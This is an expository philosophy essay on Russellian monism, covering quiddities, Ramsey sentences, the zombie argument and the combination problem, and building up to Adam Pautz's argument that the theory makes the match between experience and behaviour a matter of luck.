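# Russellian monism and the problem of psychophysical luck

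## What Russellian monism says about matter and consciousness

Russellian monism is the view that physics describes only the structure of matter, and that the unknown intrinsic properties underlying this structure at least partly constitute conscious experience. It is named after Bertrand Russell, who argued in the 1920s that physics leaves the inner nature of matter open. Grover Maxwell and Michael Lockwood took up the idea again in the 1970s and 1980s, and David Chalmers, whose work did much to revive interest in it, gave it its present name in the late 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*, the first Russellian monist may have been Leibniz. He reasoned that a body's extension consists of relations among its parts, and the extension of those parts consists of relations among theirs, so something other than relations must underlie them.

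In *A Dilemma for Russellian Monists About Consciousness*, Adam Pautz (2015) argues that Russellian monists, like dualists, have to treat it as a kind of luck that our experiences fit our behaviour. Understanding this objection, one of several to the theory, requires knowing what the theory claims and why someone would hold it.

### Physicalism, dualism and the room between them

"Consciousness" in this debate means phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone has a migraine or looks at a red sunset. Phenomenal properties consist in what it is like to have such experiences.

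Standard physicalists believe that physical structure and function suffice for consciousness. Once the particles, their arrangement and the laws are in place, so are the pains and the colours. Much of the case for this view rests on causal closure, the claim that every physical event with a cause has a full physical explanation. Chalmers (2013) lays out the argument in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*. A pain seems to make an arm move, but if closure holds, the movement already has a full physical explanation. Unless the movement has two independent sets of causes, the pain must exist in virtue of something physical, much as a billiard ball's motion exists in virtue of the motion of its particles.

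Dualists think that no amount of physical structure can constitute an experience. They hold that phenomenal properties are fundamental and that special psychophysical laws link them to brain states. They then have to say either that experiences have no physical effects or that physical explanations have gaps that experiences fill, and neither option is comfortable. Dualism is also inelegant. Stoljar observes in *Four Kinds of Russellian Monism* that a fairly small stock of laws presumably governs the physical properties, while the dualist needs a separate set of laws connecting very complex physical states with experiences.

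Russellian monists want a theory that is as economical as physicalism but doesn't leave out consciousness, as physicalism seems to. They look for it by examining the nature of the physical. Stoljar notes that philosophers of mind have argued at length about whether experience is physical but have said remarkably little about what a physical property is.

### Physics and structure

Russellian monism combines three theses: physics describes only structure, intrinsic properties called quiddities fill the basic physical roles, and these quiddities help make up consciousness.

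"Structure" here means what one can say of the world in logical, mathematical, spatiotemporal and causal or lawlike terms alone. Take mass. A physics student learns that a body with more mass is harder to accelerate and attracts other bodies more strongly. All of this concerns what mass does. One can make the point exact with a device called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Stoljar gives the recipe, following David Lewis: write the whole theory as one long sentence, take out the names of the theoretical properties, put variables in their place, and write "there exist" in front. Here is a toy theory with two such names in it:

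> It is a law that, for any two particles *a* and *b* at distance *r*, *b*'s contribution to *a*'s acceleration towards *b* is (G · mass(*a*) · mass(*b*) − k · charge(*a*) · charge(*b*)) / (mass(*a*) · *r*²).

G and k are constants. The part with G is the gravitational pull, the part with k is the electrical push between like charges, and dividing by the mass of *a* captures its resistance to being accelerated. Now replace "mass" and "charge" by variables:

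> There exist quantities X and Y such that it is a law that, for any two particles *a* and *b* at distance *r*, *b* contributes to the acceleration of *a* towards *b* the amount (G · X(*a*) · X(*b*) − k · Y(*a*) · Y(*b*)) / (X(*a*) · *r*²).

The second sentence implies everything the first does about how particles move, but it contains no word for mass or charge. It uses only logic ("there exist", "any"), arithmetic, distance, acceleration and the notion of a law. It implies that some property plays the role of mass and some property plays the role of charge, but not what those properties are. A Ramsey sentence for all of fundamental physics would be far longer, with a variable for every basic property and a full account of where everything is, but Chalmers finds it plausible that it too would need only structural vocabulary.

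"Structural" does not mean the same as "relational". A ball's roundness is an intrinsic property of the ball, yet physicists can describe it. Derk Pereboom's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, is that roundness is only relatively intrinsic, because the ball has it in virtue of spatial relations among its parts. The properties that physics leaves out would be absolutely intrinsic, with no such relations behind them. There is also a limit to how many terms one can replace. Alter and Nagasawa, in *What is Russellian Monism?*, recall an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. If one replaces every term, including "law" and "distance", then any collection of the right number of things will satisfy the sentence, and physics becomes nearly empty. So the notions of law and cause have to keep their ordinary meaning, as in the toy example.

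Russell (1927) wrote in *The Analysis of Matter* that "we know nothing of the intrinsic quality of the physical world". He thought that people know the external world only by inference from their perceptions, and that they can infer little about it beyond its structure. When a dictaphone records a conversation, the sounds that a listener hears, the disturbance at the machine and the marks on the record all share a structure, but no one can tell whether they are alike in other ways.

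Few would now defend the thesis on those grounds. Stoljar points out that many philosophers reject Russell's theory of perception, and that even someone who accepts it might wonder why our hypotheses about the world should be limited to structure. As Stoljar reads him, Chalmers keeps the conclusion but drops the theory of perception, and simply characterises physics as what is stated in a Ramsey sentence with structural vocabulary. This claim is more modest and more defensible. It is most secure for current physics, and it is harder to say whether it would hold for every possible successor.

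### Quiddities

In the toy theory, some pair of quantities must fill the roles of X and Y. A quiddity is an intrinsic property that fills a basic physical role of this kind, such as that of mass or charge. The usual motivation for positing quiddities is an analogy with everyday dispositions. A ball tends to roll when pushed because it is round. Likewise, a particle's tendency to repel other particles should rest on some property of the particle.

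The analogy is not compelling. Philosophers such as James Ladyman and Don Ross hold that the world may be structure all the way down, with nothing filling the roles. Russell complained, in a line that Chalmers quotes, that on such a view the things in the world would merely be each other's washing. Chalmers grants that the purely structural view is respectable, and claims only that a world with quiddities is perfectly coherent and that there is little clear evidence against it. So the second thesis is a posit, accepted for what it can explain.

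If there are quiddities, we seem unable to find out what they are, as Lewis argued in *Ramseyan Humility*. Suppose the properties F and G make the Ramsey sentence of our world true. In another possible world, F* and G* might make the same sentence true. Every measurement depends on how things push, pull and move, and these would be the same in both worlds, so no measurement could reveal which pair we have. An assignment of quiddities specifies which quiddity fills which basic role. The Ramsey sentence is compatible with many assignments, at least if quiddities don't fill their roles necessarily, which some philosophers dispute. Pautz gives deliberately strange examples: perhaps yellowness fills the role of charge and blueness the role of mass, or perhaps tiny experiences fill both.

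On Lewis's view, F and F* need differ only in being two distinct properties, the way two exactly similar coins differ. Stoljar argues that ignorance of which one is present is useless for explaining consciousness, because the difference between pain and no pain is surely a difference in quality. Russellian monists need quiddities with a character of their own, so that swapping one for another would change what the world is like and not just which property fills a given role.

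### Quiddities and experience

Lewis believed that quiddities exist and that we are ignorant of them, but he remained a standard physicalist. He did not accept that quiddities help make up consciousness.

Pautz explains the view by contrasting experience with mountains. A world with exactly our structure but different quiddities would still have mountains, because the existence of a mountain depends only on how matter behaves and where it is. Nobody there could detect any difference, even with the best microscope. Nearly everything we talk about is like this, but Russellian monists make an exception for experience. They say that you feel pain partly in virtue of which quiddities your brain contains, and that a brain with the same structure but the wrong quiddities would not feel anything.

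Structure still matters a good deal to consciousness. Rocks and brains consist of the same kinds of particles, so they contain the same few quiddities, yet rocks presumably do not see red. Seeing red must therefore consist in having parts with the right quiddities in the right arrangement.

Pautz illustrates this with an imaginary flat world of pixels, whose inhabitants are made of yellow pixels. They can observe large patterns but not single pixels. They work out a correct physics of their world, in which unobservable pixels have spatial positions and a few properties, X, Y and Z, that obey strict laws, much as simple rules in Conway's Game of Life fix how a grid of cells changes from step to step. This physics includes no colours, so the inhabitants are baffled by their own bright yellow faces and wonder how yellow could come from positions and rules. Some argue that it could not, because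 they can conceive of all the same pixel facts without any yellow faces.

Then a few of them realize that their physics doesn't specify what X, Y and Z are. If X is yellowness, nothing is left to explain, because enough yellow pixels in the shape of a face make a yellow face. The gap was there because they had left out a property, since their methods could not reveal it. Russellian monists think we are in the same position with our experiences. On their view, a being of unlimited intelligence that knew both the quiddities and the structure could work out from those alone who is in pain and who sees red.

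### The zombie argument

The pixel people's conceivability argument has a famous counterpart in our world, the zombie argument, which Chalmers uses against physicalism. A zombie is a creature physically identical to a human being but without experience. Let P be the conjunction of all the microphysical truths about the universe, and let Q be some truth about experience, such as "I am conscious".

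1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If that is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.

Therefore physicalism is false. Something is "conceivable" if we cannot rule it out by reasoning alone, and "metaphysically possible" if the world could have been that way. The last premise rests on the idea that if God could have made all the physics without making any experience, then experience is something over and above the physics.

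Standard physicalists deny either that zombies are conceivable or that their conceivability shows they are possible. The first answer seems to require that words for experience be defined by function, which most philosophers find hard to believe about pain. The second commits physicalists to a necessary connection between brain and experience that no reasoning could uncover, and Chalmers doubts that such necessities exist anywhere else.

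Russellian monists answer differently, by asking what P includes. When people imagine a zombie, they hold fixed the particles, the laws and the arrangement of the brain, and take away the experience. They do not hold the quiddities fixed, because they have no idea what the quiddities are, so they conceive only of the structure without consciousness. Chalmers calls an unconscious creature that shares only our structure a structural zombie, and one that also shares our quiddities a categorical zombie. At best, the argument shows that structural zombies are possible, which is enough to refute standard physicalism. Refuting Russellian monism would require categorical zombies, and no one is in a position to say that they are conceivable.

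In Stoljar's analogy, you know that a very large box of fruit contains citrus fruit, but you don't know what else is in it. Someone says, "I can conceive of a box exactly like this one in every respect but with no apples in it, so there could be such a box." The right response is that he has only conceived of a box with citrus fruit and no apples. He doesn't know whether that box is exactly like this one, because he doesn't know whether this one has apples.

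This defence seems sound, but it gives no positive reason to think that quiddities yield experience, since our ignorance of them is not evidence that they do. Russellian monists must also accept that structural zombies are possible. In some possible world the physics is the same as here and people talk and wince as they do here, but a different assignment of quiddities leaves them without any inner life. In a phrase Pautz uses as an epigraph, John Hawthorne says that quiddity switching "turns the lights on and off". Pautz adds that anyone who accepts structural zombies because they are conceivable is under pressure to take similar reasoning about experience seriously elsewhere, and that this makes the fit between experience and behaviour a further puzzle for the theory.

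Russellian monists answer the argument from causal closure in a similar way. If quiddities fill the roles of mass and charge, then quiddities do the attracting and repelling, and this requires no gaps in physical explanations. An experience made up of quiddities could then have effects through them, as a billiard ball has effects through its particles. Chalmers concludes that the physical world is causally closed when its quiddities are included. A purely structural explanation of an arm's movement would be incomplete because it would describe the roles but omit the quiddities that fill them.

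### Whether this is physicalism

Pautz counts Russellian monism as a form of physicalism on the grounds that quiddities obey the laws of physics and are the same in conscious and unconscious matter. On one way of thinking, they are mass and charge. He also regards the question of whether the view is physicalist as verbal. Chalmers largely agrees. He distinguishes narrow physicalism, on which structural truths account for all the truths about experience, from broad physicalism, on which truths about quiddities can be part of the account. Russellian monism is physicalist only in the broad sense.

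Others classify Russellian monism differently. Goff contrasts it with physicalism in *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism*. Alter and Nagasawa think its classification depends on what the quiddities turn out to be, so there can be physicalist, dualist, idealist and neutral versions.

One dispute here is about more than terminology. Kevin Morris and Christopher Devlin Brown have argued that a physicalist cannot allow any fundamental property whose identity lies in its connection with experience, and that quiddities may be such properties. If God could have made the whole structure of the world with other quiddities, or with none, then the only reason for making ours seems to be to produce experience. Alter and Coleman reply in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties* that this confuses why philosophers posit quiddities with what quiddities are. Astronomers posited Neptune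 to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but causing those irregularities is not part of what makes Neptune the planet it is. A quiddity could likewise have a nature of its own and ground experience because of that nature. The reply is sound but incomplete, because it does not say what that nature might be.

### The versions of the theory

On the panpsychist version, the quiddities are experiential. The property that fills the role of mass, for example, might be an extremely simple kind of experience that comes in degrees, as mass does. Chalmers expects a quark's experience to be much simpler than an experience of red, just as an experience of red is much simpler than a stream of conscious thought. The view does not require rocks or tables to have experiences as wholes. Many people, including John Searle, find the view absurd, but it is hard to turn that reaction into an argument.

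On the panprotopsychist version the quiddities are not experiential but compose experience when suitably combined. As it stands, that description would also cover ordinary physicalism, since ordinary physicalists believe that unfeeling particles add up to feeling brains. Chalmers therefore adds that the properties in question must be distinct from structural ones, and that truths about them, perhaps with truths about structure, must entail the truths about experience in a way that reasoning alone could discover. The clearest example is Sam Coleman's panqualityism. According to Coleman (2016), in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, the world ultimately consists of qualities like the ones we meet in experience, only with nobody experiencing them. An unexperienced redness might fill the role of charge. (Pautz requires "phenomenal" quiddities, but he uses the word broadly enough to cover qualities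 such as red as well as experiences, so his account has room for Coleman's view.)

Pereboom has suggested another candidate, perfect solidity, an idea he finds in Locke. It is the property that makes a body impenetrable, as opposed to the mere disposition to keep other bodies out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that perfect solidity seems too easy to understand. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, a scientist named Mary learns all of physics in a black-and-white room and still does not know what it is like to see red. If Mary could grasp perfect solidity in her room too, then it is not what she is missing. Some critics think the same is true of any non-experiential quiddity. Torin Alter has answered that Mary's lessons convey only what the colourless language of science can express, and that this language may be unable to express some truths about such quiddities.

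Pautz distinguishes reductive and primitivist versions of Russellian monism, which differ on how a whole person's experiences relate to the underlying quiddities. Either version is compatible with either view of what the quiddities are. On the reductive version, experiences are identical with complex physical properties that include quiddities. For example, seeing red might just be having parts with quiddities X, Y and Z in the arrangement that forms a certain brain state B, in the same sense that being a vixen is being a female fox. Maxwell held roughly this view. The reductive version is economical because identities add no new laws.

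On the primitivist version, experiences are irreducible, and basic laws ground them in the quiddities. Pautz models this on G. E. Moore's view that goodness is a simple property that can't be defined in other terms, yet nothing is good unless some other property makes it good. These claims are consistent. We can tell by reflection that being scarlet makes a thing red, though many philosophers deny that redness can be defined as a list of its shades. But the primitivist needs a special law for each link between quiddities and experience, and Pautz thinks these laws complicate the theory about as much as the dualist's psychophysical laws do.

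Pautz's objection to the reductive version concerns reference. Suppose that Russell, looking at a tomato, has a twin with exactly the same brain structure but different, non-phenomenal quiddities. Both are in brain state B, but only Russell has the richer property B+, which is being in B with the right quiddities. When Russell says "this experience", the reductive Russellian monist must hold that he is talking about B+, or his twin would have the experience as well. But B and B+ are both present whenever Russell speaks, and they are equally good candidates for the cause of his words. Pautz can find nothing that would make the words pick out B+ instead of B. Every reductive theory of experience has to explain how our words pick out the right physical property, but the task is harder here because nobody could ever detect the difference between B and B+. Pautz thinks that the primitivist escapes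 this objection. If so, Russellian monists must choose between a simpler, reductive version that has a problem about reference and a primitivist version that avoids the problem but needs many extra laws.

### The combination problem

The best-known difficulty for all these versions is the combination problem, which is to explain how the quiddities of countless particles combine into the experience of one person. William James gave the classic statement in the 1890s. He argued that if you pack a hundred feelings together as closely as you like, each is still shut up in itself, and a hundred-and-first feeling belonging to the whole group would be a new fact that no one could deduce from the others. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, divides the problem into parts. One concerns subjects, since it seems that any number of small subjects could exist without a further, larger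 one. Another concerns qualities, since physicists recognise only a handful of basic properties, and a handful of basic qualities seem too few to produce every colour, smell and pain. A third concerns structure, since the layout of a visual field does not resemble the layout of a brain. Panprotopsychists don't need to merge small subjects into large ones, but they have to explain how things that are not subjects can make up a subject. Chalmers judged that no proposed solution had gained much support.

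The problem also bears on the reply to the zombie argument, which relied on our ignorance of what the quiddities are. Once a panpsychist says that they are simple experiences, we can conceive of a new zombie that has all our physics and all our particles' experiences but no experience of its own as a whole. The pixel people's case was easier, because yellow pixels and yellow faces share a colour. Pautz raises a related worry about big differences in experience. The brains of someone wide awake and someone sound asleep contain the same few quiddities in somewhat different arrangements. According to Russellian monists, structure alone would never reveal that one person has a rich inner life and the other has none. It is unclear how learning what the quiddities are could reveal it, since both brains contain the same ones.

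Pautz takes both problems seriously but sets them aside. Panpsychists and panprotopsychists may yet explain how quiddities combine, but his puzzle about luck would remain, because it concerns which experiences the combination yields.

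## What it means for experience to match behaviour

Psychophysical harmony is the fit between experiences and the behaviour, judgments and reports that accompany them. For example, someone who touches a hot stove feels pain and pulls her hand away, and someone who looks at a coin has an experience of a round thing and says that the coin is round. A mismatch world would have the same physical structure as ours, so people there would make the same movements and speak the same words, but their experiences would not suit what they did and said.

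An experience can suit a response by giving the person a reason for it, as pain gives her a reason to pull her hand away. Pautz calls this normative harmony. If the response is a remark or thought about the experience, the experience can also suit it by making it true. Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, call this semantic harmony.

### Experiences and reasons

In *Consciousness and Coincidence*, Pautz (2020) defines normative harmony as a pattern in the psychophysical laws. A physical-functional state is a state described in terms of physics and of causes and effects. There is normative harmony if, whenever an experience C occurs with such a state P, C is distinct from P and the reasons that C provides by its essence agree with the speech and other behaviour that P causes.

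A reason in this sense is a consideration in favour of something, and other considerations can outweigh it. A dental patient has a reason to pull away from the drill and a better reason to stay in the chair. C provides a reason "by its essence" if providing it is part of what it is to be C, so that C would provide it wherever C occurred. "In every case" is probably too strong, since people do sometimes prod an aching tooth, but a general tendency is enough to raise the puzzle. The puzzle doesn't depend on psychophysical laws either. Dualists think that such laws settle which experience goes with which brain state, while Russellian monists think that this depends on the assignment of quiddities.

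Cutter and Crummett distinguish hedonic harmony, which concerns reasons to seek or avoid things, from epistemic harmony, which concerns reasons to believe them. In their example of hedonic harmony, an injury produces a brain state that makes the person avoid whatever hurt her. This state also comes with pain, which is bad to have and which she has reason to avoid. It is unsurprising that a brain state detects damage and produces avoidance, since animals without one would not last long. But it is surprising that this state comes with pain, when it could conceivably have come with pleasure or a neutral feeling. William James thought that natural selection could explain this if feelings affect behaviour, but *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*, in *Scientific American*, points out that creatures with pain and pleasure exchanged would pass on their genes just as well,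 as long as they ate and reproduced.

Pautz describes a swap of this kind between tastes. Eating rotten flesh produces one neural pattern, which makes people withdraw, and eating oranges produces another, which makes them eat more. In a physically identical world with the two tastes swapped, oranges would taste like rotten flesh, yet people would gobble them up and say that they taste great. Pautz concedes that such people would be absurd from the standpoint of reason, but warns against confusing this absurdity with impossibility.

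For epistemic harmony, suppose that you look at a ball. Your brain enters a state that makes you say "this is round" and curve your hands to pick the ball up. That state comes with a visual experience in which something round seems to be in front of you, and the experience gives you a reason to believe that something round is there. If the same brain state had come with an experience of a triangle, or of random static, your hands and your words would have been the same but you would have had no such reason. (Goff has raised a parallel puzzle about conscious thoughts, which mostly make sense in the light of what people see and do.)

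These matches are remarkable because an experience gives reasons for some responses and not others. The taste of rotten flesh gives you a reason to spit, and perhaps to check the rest of the meal, but no reason to wave, sing or conclude that a coin is round. At any moment a person also has very few of the experiences she could have, and makes very few of the responses she could make. If a woman stepping off a kerb and a man threading a needle swapped experiences while their bodies carried on as before, neither would have much reason for what they were doing. So most ways of pairing experiences with responses would produce little harmony.

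### Experiences and reports

People who look at a tomato, an orange and a lawn will say that their experience of the tomato's colour is more like their experience of the orange's than their experience of the lawn's. They are right, and this is a case of semantic harmony. If the colour experiences that go with oranges and lawns were swapped while everything physical stayed the same, people would still say that the tomato experience is more like the orange experience. They would be wrong, because the tomato would look red to them, the orange green and the lawn orange.

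Cutter and Crummett find the same kind of match in reports about consciousness in general. Philosophers and others say that consciousness is something more than information processing in the brain. If causal closure holds, a full physical explanation of these reports need not mention experiences. Structural zombies would make the same reports, and the reports would be false. People also report that seeing a red ball acquaints them with redness and roundness. If the same brain state had been accompanied by a ringing in the ears instead, they would still have reported that their experience acquainted them with redness and roundness.

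Some rearrangements of experience would leave our reports true. Consider people who are physically just like us but have the experience we call greenish when they look at a ripe tomato. They say "I am having a reddish experience". Cutter and Crummett think it plausible that this report is true, though it sounds mistaken. Their reason is that experiences help to fix what words for experiences mean, so these people's word "reddish" refers to the experience that tomatoes give them. On this view, nobody is lucky to have escaped this sort of inversion.

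The same defence does not work for "more like". People apply those words to sounds, faces and prices as well as colours, so swapping two colour experiences would hardly change their meaning. An inversion that preserved every similarity among colours would still leave semantic harmony intact, because every comparison people made would remain true. Semantic harmony fails only when the relations among experiences, their structure or their value do not match people's reports. Cutter and Crummett give the extreme example of laws under which everybody experiences the same buzzing noise whatever state their brain is in.

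Semantic and epistemic harmony often occur together, because an experience that makes a report true will often justify it too. But they are different, since someone who thinks nothing ever justifies anything can still agree that reddish experiences are more like orangish ones than greenish ones, and that it is therefore true to say so.

### Correlation and correspondence

Cutter and Crummett use an example about two machines that print words and make sounds to answer the objection that the brain alone explains why experience matches behaviour. On this objection, one brain state causes both the pain and the withdrawal, or both the colour experience and the report, so we should expect them to occur together.

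One machine always makes a crunching sound before it prints HIGH, a soft buzz before LOUD and a hum before RISING. A mechanism that produces both the words and the sounds would completely explain this perfect correlation. The other machine makes a high-pitched noise before it prints HIGH, a loud noise before LOUD and a rising tone before RISING. It may also contain a mechanism that produces both, but if someone told you only that, you would still want to know why the sounds are the ones the words describe.

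Appealing to a common cause in the brain has the same limitation. In the world where oranges taste like rotten flesh and people still take a second helping, a single brain state also causes both the taste and the behaviour, so the two are correlated as reliably as they are here. Since a common cause explains the correlation equally well in harmonious and disharmonious worlds, it can't explain why ours is harmonious.

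The machines illustrate semantic correspondence, but the same argument applies to reasons. If a brain state causes both withdrawal and some feeling, the two will regularly occur together, but it does not follow that the feeling gives a reason to withdraw.

### Pautz's three assumptions

Chalmers suggested that the match looks lucky if the brain processes behind our reports could have occurred without consciousness. Pautz thinks this possibility is not enough to create a puzzle. Someone who identified experiences with carbon-based brain states would agree that silicon creatures could say everything we say without having experiences. On that view, we would be lucky to be made of carbon, but nobody would find this miraculous.

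Pautz proposes three assumptions instead. The first, distinctness, is that experiences are distinct from all the physical-functional states of persons. The second, essential normative significance, is that experiences provide reasons by their nature. For example, part of what it is to experience a round, reddish thing may be that you then have a reason to believe such a thing is present. The third is causal closure, which Pautz takes to rule out downward causation, in which experiences change what the brain does.

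Pautz combines these assumptions in a case that is easiest to follow under epiphenomenalist dualism, the view that experiences are non-physical and have no physical effects. Different laws might have given every human brain state the same experience, a lukewarm sensation all over the body. We would be "blind as bats" and, in Pautz's words, "nearly zombies". Because of causal closure, however, we would still drive cars, review restaurants and argue about paintings. Our one simple sensation would give us a reason for almost nothing we did.

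The puzzle depends on each assumption. If experiences were not distinct from brain states, there would not be two things that could fail to match, which is why identity theorists can hope to avoid the puzzle. Without causal closure, dualists could say that people withdraw from pain because it is bad, so that their behaviour follows their reasons. And if experiences did not provide reasons by their nature, the lukewarm sensation might give a driver a reason to brake just because it regularly occurred when she was about to brake.

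Pautz's argument works even if brain states could not have occurred without the experiences that accompany them. He considers emergent physicalists, who hold that brain states ground experiences as further, irreducible properties, and that the laws of this grounding are necessary. They still have a long list of basic laws, each of which happens to pair a brain state with an experience that suits what the brain state does. Calling each law necessary doesn't explain why they all fit this pattern. The point matters for the primitivist version of Russellian monism, which also includes basic laws for the grounding of experiences.

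Russellian monists accept causal closure if quiddities count as physical causes. They also accept a form of distinctness, since they all deny that structure and function suffice for experience. On the reductive version, though, experiences are distinct only from what physics describes. Russellian monism leaves open whether experiences provide reasons by their nature, so its defenders could try to escape the puzzle by denying that they do.

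### Whether pain is bad because of how it feels

One way to deny it is to say that pain is bad only because we dislike it. Kinakin reports in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)* that the most popular view of pleasant experiences is arguably that they feel good because the person is getting something she wants. The view solves the puzzle if wanting a feeling to stop is, roughly, being disposed to get away from it. Then a bad feeling just is a feeling that people tend to get away from, and hedonic harmony is no more surprising than people tending to buy bestsellers.

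Some medical evidence suggests that people can feel pain without disliking it. After a frontal lobotomy, patients have reported that they still feel pain but don't much mind it, and most philosophers agree that whatever these patients feel is not bad. Kahane says in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience* that philosophers tend to misreport the lobotomy cases, because it is unclear whether the patients were completely indifferent. He thinks a better example is pain asymbolia, a disorder in which people seem to feel pain with no dislike at all.

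These cases suggest that the bare sensation is not what makes pain bad, but they leave open whether the dislike is itself something we feel. Kahane argues that it is, because otherwise someone could have exactly the total experience you have in agony and yet enjoy it, which he thinks is unintelligible. He also cites a patient with a different brain lesion who reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. The patient wanted to avoid the feeling but could not describe it in any other way. He seems to have felt the dislike without the usual sensation.

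*The dilemma for attitude theories of pleasure* uses the same thought against those who explain pleasure by an attitude such as liking. If the attitude need not be felt, the same experience could be a pleasure for one person and not for another. If it must be felt, these theorists lose their main objection to the rival view that pleasure is a matter of how experiences feel, namely that the pleasures of a hot bath and a good joke have no feeling in common. Kahane, who thinks the dislike is felt, replies that his view does not require all unpleasant experiences to share one specific feeling. Scarlet and turquoise look nothing alike, but both are colours, and he thinks very different experiences can all be unpleasant in a similar way.

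The view that pain is bad because we dislike it does not help with the puzzle if the dislike is felt. Cutter and Crummett observe that one can then ask why felt dislike goes with withdrawal rather than eager pursuit. The puzzle is removed only if the dislike consists in causal relations, ultimately to outward behaviour and physical stimuli.

Against that version, Cutter and Crummett offer a thought experiment in which someone is tortured for an hour and a mind with no body has exactly the same experience from beginning to end. The bodiless mind's experience has no connection with behaviour or stimuli. If the victim's agony were bad only because of such connections, the bodiless mind's agony would not be bad at all, which Cutter and Crummett find incredible. They add that in the middle of intense pain you might wonder, as Descartes did, whether you have a body, but you would not need to settle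 that question to know that the pain was bad.

The example is convincing, but it doesn't refute a more careful version of the view. Pautz notes that one can tie the word "bad" to the responses people actually have, so that a feeling people dislike in the actual world counts as bad in every possible situation. The duplicate's agony is then bad after all. People in the world of exchanged tastes pursue what is bad by our standard, but they could equally tie "bad" to their own responses, and by that standard we pursue what is bad. If neither standard is better, we are not lucky to be in our world rather than theirs.

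Pautz objects that the proposal still makes pain's badness depend on something other than what pain itself is. He is right, but the proposal's defenders willingly accept this consequence. He ultimately says it is "just obvious" that some experiences are essentially good or bad. Most people who have been in severe pain will agree with him. Still, no one has proved this very firm conviction, and its opponents can explain it away, though doing so has drawbacks.

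There is a parallel dispute about belief. Reliabilists hold that an experience justifies a belief because it belongs to a process that mostly produces true beliefs, not because of how things look to the person. On this view, the same experience could have justified quite different beliefs if it had played a different causal role. Cutter and Crummett reply with the example of a brain in a vat that has had all your experiences since birth. Its belief that there are hand-shaped things at its sides is false, but seems as justified as yours.

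Our knowledge of colours is a further reason to think that experience can support belief without help from the surroundings. *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness* (Pautz 2017) describes a case in which Mary leaves her black-and-white room and immediately hallucinates a purple oval between a blue sphere and a green cube. Nothing in front of her has these colours, yet she is in a position to know that blue is more like purple than like green. A reliabilist could answer that comparing colours in this way is itself a reliable process, so the example does not settle the issue. But it does make it harder to say that what an experience justifies depends on its links with outside objects.

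### What remains if there are no reasons

Normative error theorists deny that there are any reasons. They hold that pain is not bad and visual experiences justify nothing, so there is no normative harmony to explain. Cutter and Crummett find this unacceptable because they think the badness of excruciating pain is about as self-evident as anything in philosophy. Error theorists will not be persuaded by that, but their view also commits them to rejecting reasons that have nothing to do with consciousness.

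Cutter and Crummett point out that semantic harmony is largely untouched even if the error theorist is right, or if experiences give us reasons only through what they cause. Comparisons between experiences are true or false whether or not anyone has a reason for anything. However, the remaining pattern is narrower than the one they begin with, because it no longer includes remarks such as "this experience is bad in itself". For the error theorist, these remarks are false in every world, and someone who thinks that badness depends on behaviour can't use them as independent evidence of a match.

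This greatly weakens the most dramatic examples. If pain and pleasure changed places, people would say "that hurts" about a feeling that we call pleasant. By the reasoning about tomatoes, "hurts" in their language might refer to that feeling, in which case they would be speaking truly. It is hard to say what has gone wrong unless we claim that the feeling gives them a reason to seek it. The exchange would still make some reports false if it disturbed the order among feelings, for example if a feeling that people described as growing stronger were fading.

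The example of the lukewarm world holds up better. People there have only one experience, yet they would say that red is more like orange than green, that the pain in their foot is worse than it was yesterday, and that the music has grown louder. A determined interpreter could try to make these remarks true by taking them to be about differences between brain states, but the speakers mean to compare their experiences.

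## Pautz's argument from the experiential lottery

Pautz used mismatch worlds against Russellian monism five years before he defined normative harmony. The argument comes near the end of his *Dilemma*, an unpublished manuscript that he dated 15 December 2015 and called "very rough and very wordy". The title refers to the choice between the reductive and primitivist versions of Russellian monism. The argument about luck is separate, and Pautz thinks it works against both versions.

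Pautz is answering Chalmers, who recommends a Russellian sort of panpsychism because he thinks it has "the virtues of both views and the vices of neither", the views being materialism and dualism. One of the vices Chalmers lists is that dualists who deny that experiences have physical effects need special coincidences between experiences and what people say about them. If Pautz is right, Russellian monists need coincidences too. He concludes that nobody has given a strong argument for preferring Russellian monism to its rivals, not that it is false.

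### Three mismatch worlds

Pautz starts with dualism, where the problem is easiest to see. Dualists think the psychophysical laws are contingent, so the same brain states could have come with different experiences. Pautz describes three worlds in which they do. In all three, every neuron fires and everyone moves and speaks as they do here.

In one world, people visually experience only darkness. An experience of blackness is still an experience, so they are not blind zombies, and their hearing, touch and taste are like ours. A goalkeeper there dives the right way and afterwards describes the shot in detail, even though his visual experience was only of blackness.

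In another world, oranges taste of rotten flesh, but people eat them and act as if they liked them. Pautz remarks that these people seem worse off than we are, although nothing they do would ever show it. The case resembles the taste swap in Pautz's later paper but is simpler, because the taste of rotten flesh itself doesn't change.

In the last world, human beings are all zombies who talk about experience without having any. Rocks constantly feel severe pain throughout their bodies and can't do anything about it.

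Dualists have to allow that these worlds are possible, so they face the question of why the actual laws are harmonious. They can say there is no reason, or they can look for one, perhaps in a general tendency of the universe towards simplicity or goodness, or in a God who loves harmony. Pautz thinks any such addition would make the theory more complicated and harder to believe. He reports that Chalmers, in a personal communication, called this problem "the most serious worry" for dualism. Standard physicalists can reply that the three worlds are impossible, at least if they identify experiences with neural or functional states.

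### The argument step by step

Russellian monists don't need contingent laws to connect brains with experiences, so it isn't obvious that they share the dualist's problem. Pautz argues that what they say about zombies gives them the same problem. He doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs as follows.

1. Whatever is clearly conceivable is possible.
2. Mismatched experience is as clearly conceivable as absent experience.
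3. So there are possible mismatch worlds, which have our structure.
4. Those worlds differ from ours in their quiddities, and different assignments of quiddities yield different experiences.
5. Our assignment yields harmonious experiences.
6. That fact needs an explanation, and Russellian monists have none that comes free.

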